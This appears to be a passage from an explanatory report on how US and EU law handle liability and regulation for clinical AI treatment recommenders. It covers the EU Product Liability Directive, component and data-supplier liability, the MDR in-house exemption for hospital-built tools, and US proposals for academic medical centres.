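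Makers of software that falls outside device law also lose a possible defence against lawsuits. Under the Supreme Court's 2008 decision in *Riegel v. Medtronic*, premarket approval by the FDA blocks many claims under state law. This defence matters less for AI software, because most AI devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance, which offers much less protection.

The American Medical Association (AMA) has proposed a framework for sharing liability for clinical AI. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) describes an AMA brief that assigns separate responsibilities to physicians, developers and health care organisations. The framework is not law, and the AMA represents only the physicians. The division is still sensible, because a doctor can check a cited guideline but cannot audit millions of links.

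Lawsuits give makers and hospitals a reason to be careful, but they come only after a patient has been harmed. They also depend on the patient or her family finding out that the software contributed to the harm.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

EU law is clearer about software. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) gives 9 December 2026 as the deadline for member states to write the new Product Liability Directive into national law. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after that date, while older products stay under the 1985 directive. Because directives work through national law, a patient in a country that misses the deadline may struggle to rely on the new rules against a private company.

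The patient has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. She does not have to prove that the maker was careless. Under Recital 13, software is a product whether it runs on a device, over a network or as a cloud service. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence. It can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the patient shows that it is likely. This presumption should help when a ranking's score depends on thousands of links.

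A maker can defend itself by showing that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. This might protect a company that relied on a respected paper later exposed as fraudulent, but it is unlikely to protect one that missed a retraction notice for a year. A maker also cannot escape liability by arguing that the defect arose after sale if updates were within its control and the defect came from an update or from the lack of one needed for safety. A company that freezes its graph to keep the rankings stable therefore takes on legal as well as medical risk.

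#### Component makers and data suppliers

According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the maker of a defective component is liable alongside the maker of the final product if the component made the product defective and the final maker controlled the component's integration. Components include software and "related services", meaning digital services that the product needs to perform one of its functions. An injured patient can claim full compensation from either company.

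The position of data suppliers is less certain because recital 13 of the European Union's text also states that information is not a product. In *Krone*, decided in 2021 under the old directive, the Court of Justice similarly held that wrong advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. The newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice was injured.

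On the other hand, the new directive gives the continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system as an example of a related service. A live feed of drug warnings to a treatment platform seems very similar. No court has ruled on such a feed, but the likely positions are these:

| Supplier | Likely position under the directive |
|---|---|
| Company that sells the treatment platform | Manufacturer, liable for the whole product |
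| Company that sells the ranking software inside it | Component maker, liable if that software caused the defect |
| Commercial service that continuously feeds in drug warnings | Probably a related service, and so a component |
| Publisher of a database that the platform's maker downloads once | Probably a supplier of information, so not liable |
| Volunteers who release free, open-source software non-commercially | Not liable |

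In the last two cases, the platform's maker is still liable for defects that the outside material causes in its product, but it may not be able to recover the cost from anyone. Even with a paid component, a small software supplier can agree in its contract with the platform's maker that the maker will not recover the cost from the supplier. A data company that moves from annual downloads to a live feed should review its insurance as well as its prices.

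A hospital can also legally become a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control, for instance by retraining the ranking on its own patients' data, and then puts it into service.

The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) fills much of the compensation gap for software, and does so more clearly than US law. It provides no check on a recommender before use. It also leaves other national claims in place, including those based on contract or fault (recital 9), so a patient can still sue a doctor for negligence.

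### Tools that hospitals build for themselves

Many hospitals have staff who could build a treatment recommender from public databases and the hospital's own records. Such a tool is never sold, so rules that focus on a manufacturer and its customers fit it badly.

#### The EU's in-house exemption

Article 5(5) of the MDR exempts devices that a health institution makes and uses itself from most of the regulation, including the CE mark and the notified body. The institution must still meet the relevant safety and performance requirements. It must also:

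- work under a suitable quality management system
- document the design, performance and intended purpose
- publish a declaration that identifies the device and states that it meets the requirements
- review experience from clinical use and correct any problems
- justify why no equivalent device on the market meets its patients' needs at the appropriate level of performance

The institution may not transfer the device to another legal entity or make it on an industrial scale. A university hospital that gave its cancer platform to an independent hospital would lose the exemption, even if it charged nothing. The last condition in the list becomes harder to meet as companies certify more products. A hospital with a general guideline search tool would have to explain why a certified product such as Prof Valmed was not good enough, but a hospital with a platform for a rare childhood cancer could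 probably do so easily.

This is a reasonable compromise. Outsiders can see that the tool exists, and the authorities can ask for its documents, but nobody independent has to examine it before doctors use it. If it harms a patient, the hospital may also face product liability. In *Veedfald* (2001), a Danish public hospital prepared a kidney for transplant with a defective fluid made in the laboratory of another hospital that had the same owner. The Court of Justice held that the owner could be liable even though the fluid had never been on sale and taxpayers funded the care. The new directive expressly treats anyone who develops a product for their own use as a manufacturer.

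#### The unclear US position

The US device definition has no exemption for software that a hospital builds for its own use. Like a company's tool, a hospital's tool is not a device if it meets all four criteria. The lack of an exemption causes difficulty for hospital tools that fail a criterion, such as a sepsis alarm or a program that reads variant files.

FDA regulations exempt licensed practitioners from registering as device makers if they make devices solely for use in their own practice. Under its policy on device software, the FDA likewise does not consider a doctor a manufacturer if she writes an app for her own practice and does not promote it to others. It is uncertain whether a hospital system with thousands of doctors can rely on rules written for individual practitioners.

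In March 2025, a federal court in Texas struck down an FDA rule that would have regulated tests designed and used within a single laboratory as devices. The court held that such tests were professional services, not manufactured articles. A hospital might also argue that its own software is a professional service. But software is easier to copy and distribute than a laboratory procedure, and the FDA has long regulated it as a device, so a cautious hospital would ask the agency before relying on the analogy.

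#### Gottlieb's proposal for academic medical centres

Scott Gottlieb, the former FDA commissioner, proposed in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2026 that Congress create a separate framework for AI models that academic medical centres develop and use. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that he wants the law neither to regulate these models as commercial devices nor to leave them unregulated. Three experts who spoke to RAPS supported the plan. UC Health, an academic hospital system, made a related request in February 2026. In *Better care at lower cost through patient-centered artificial intelligence regulatory sandboxes*, it urged HHS to support sandboxes, supervised settings for trying out new technology under adapted rules.

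A separate framework for models that hospitals build makes some practical sense. A hospital can test its model on the patients it will serve, talk to the doctors who use it and switch it off the same day if a problem appears. It also has outcome data that a vendor often lacks. Requiring a new FDA submission for each significant change could discourage a hospital from correcting a model that has become less accurate.

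The first objection to a light framework is the lack of independence, because the same institution could design the tool, decide that it was safe, use it on patients and judge whether it had worked. Academic hospitals also have a stake in the tool's success, through careers, grants and possible spin-off companies. And the wrong drug does a patient the same harm whether or not her own hospital wrote the software.

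Expertise is a further problem. OR Manager (2025) summarises a *JAMA* article by legal scholars who thought that large academic centres were more likely than small community hospitals to be able to validate AI rigorously. This supports limiting the framework to academic centres, but it also means that their tools should not spread to hospitals that cannot test them, so patients at those smaller hospitals would gain little from the framework. Stanford Law School's *JAMA Report Co-Authored by Stanford Professor Michelle Mello Calls for Stronger Oversight* describes a separate report on health care AI, which called for an expanded and better-coordinated role for the FDA and other agencies, as well as shared national data for detecting harm. That report was not a response to Gottlieb, but shared detection would be harder if each hospital monitored its own models.

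These objections are stronger against self-regulation than against any separate framework. Congress could borrow the public declaration, the documentation and the ban on transfers from Article 5(5). It could also require outside review before a hospital uses a high-risk tool and require hospitals to report serious errors to a national database, neither of which the EU exemption does. A hospital that later wanted to sell its model would have to meet the ordinary device rules, with its own records as the first evidence.
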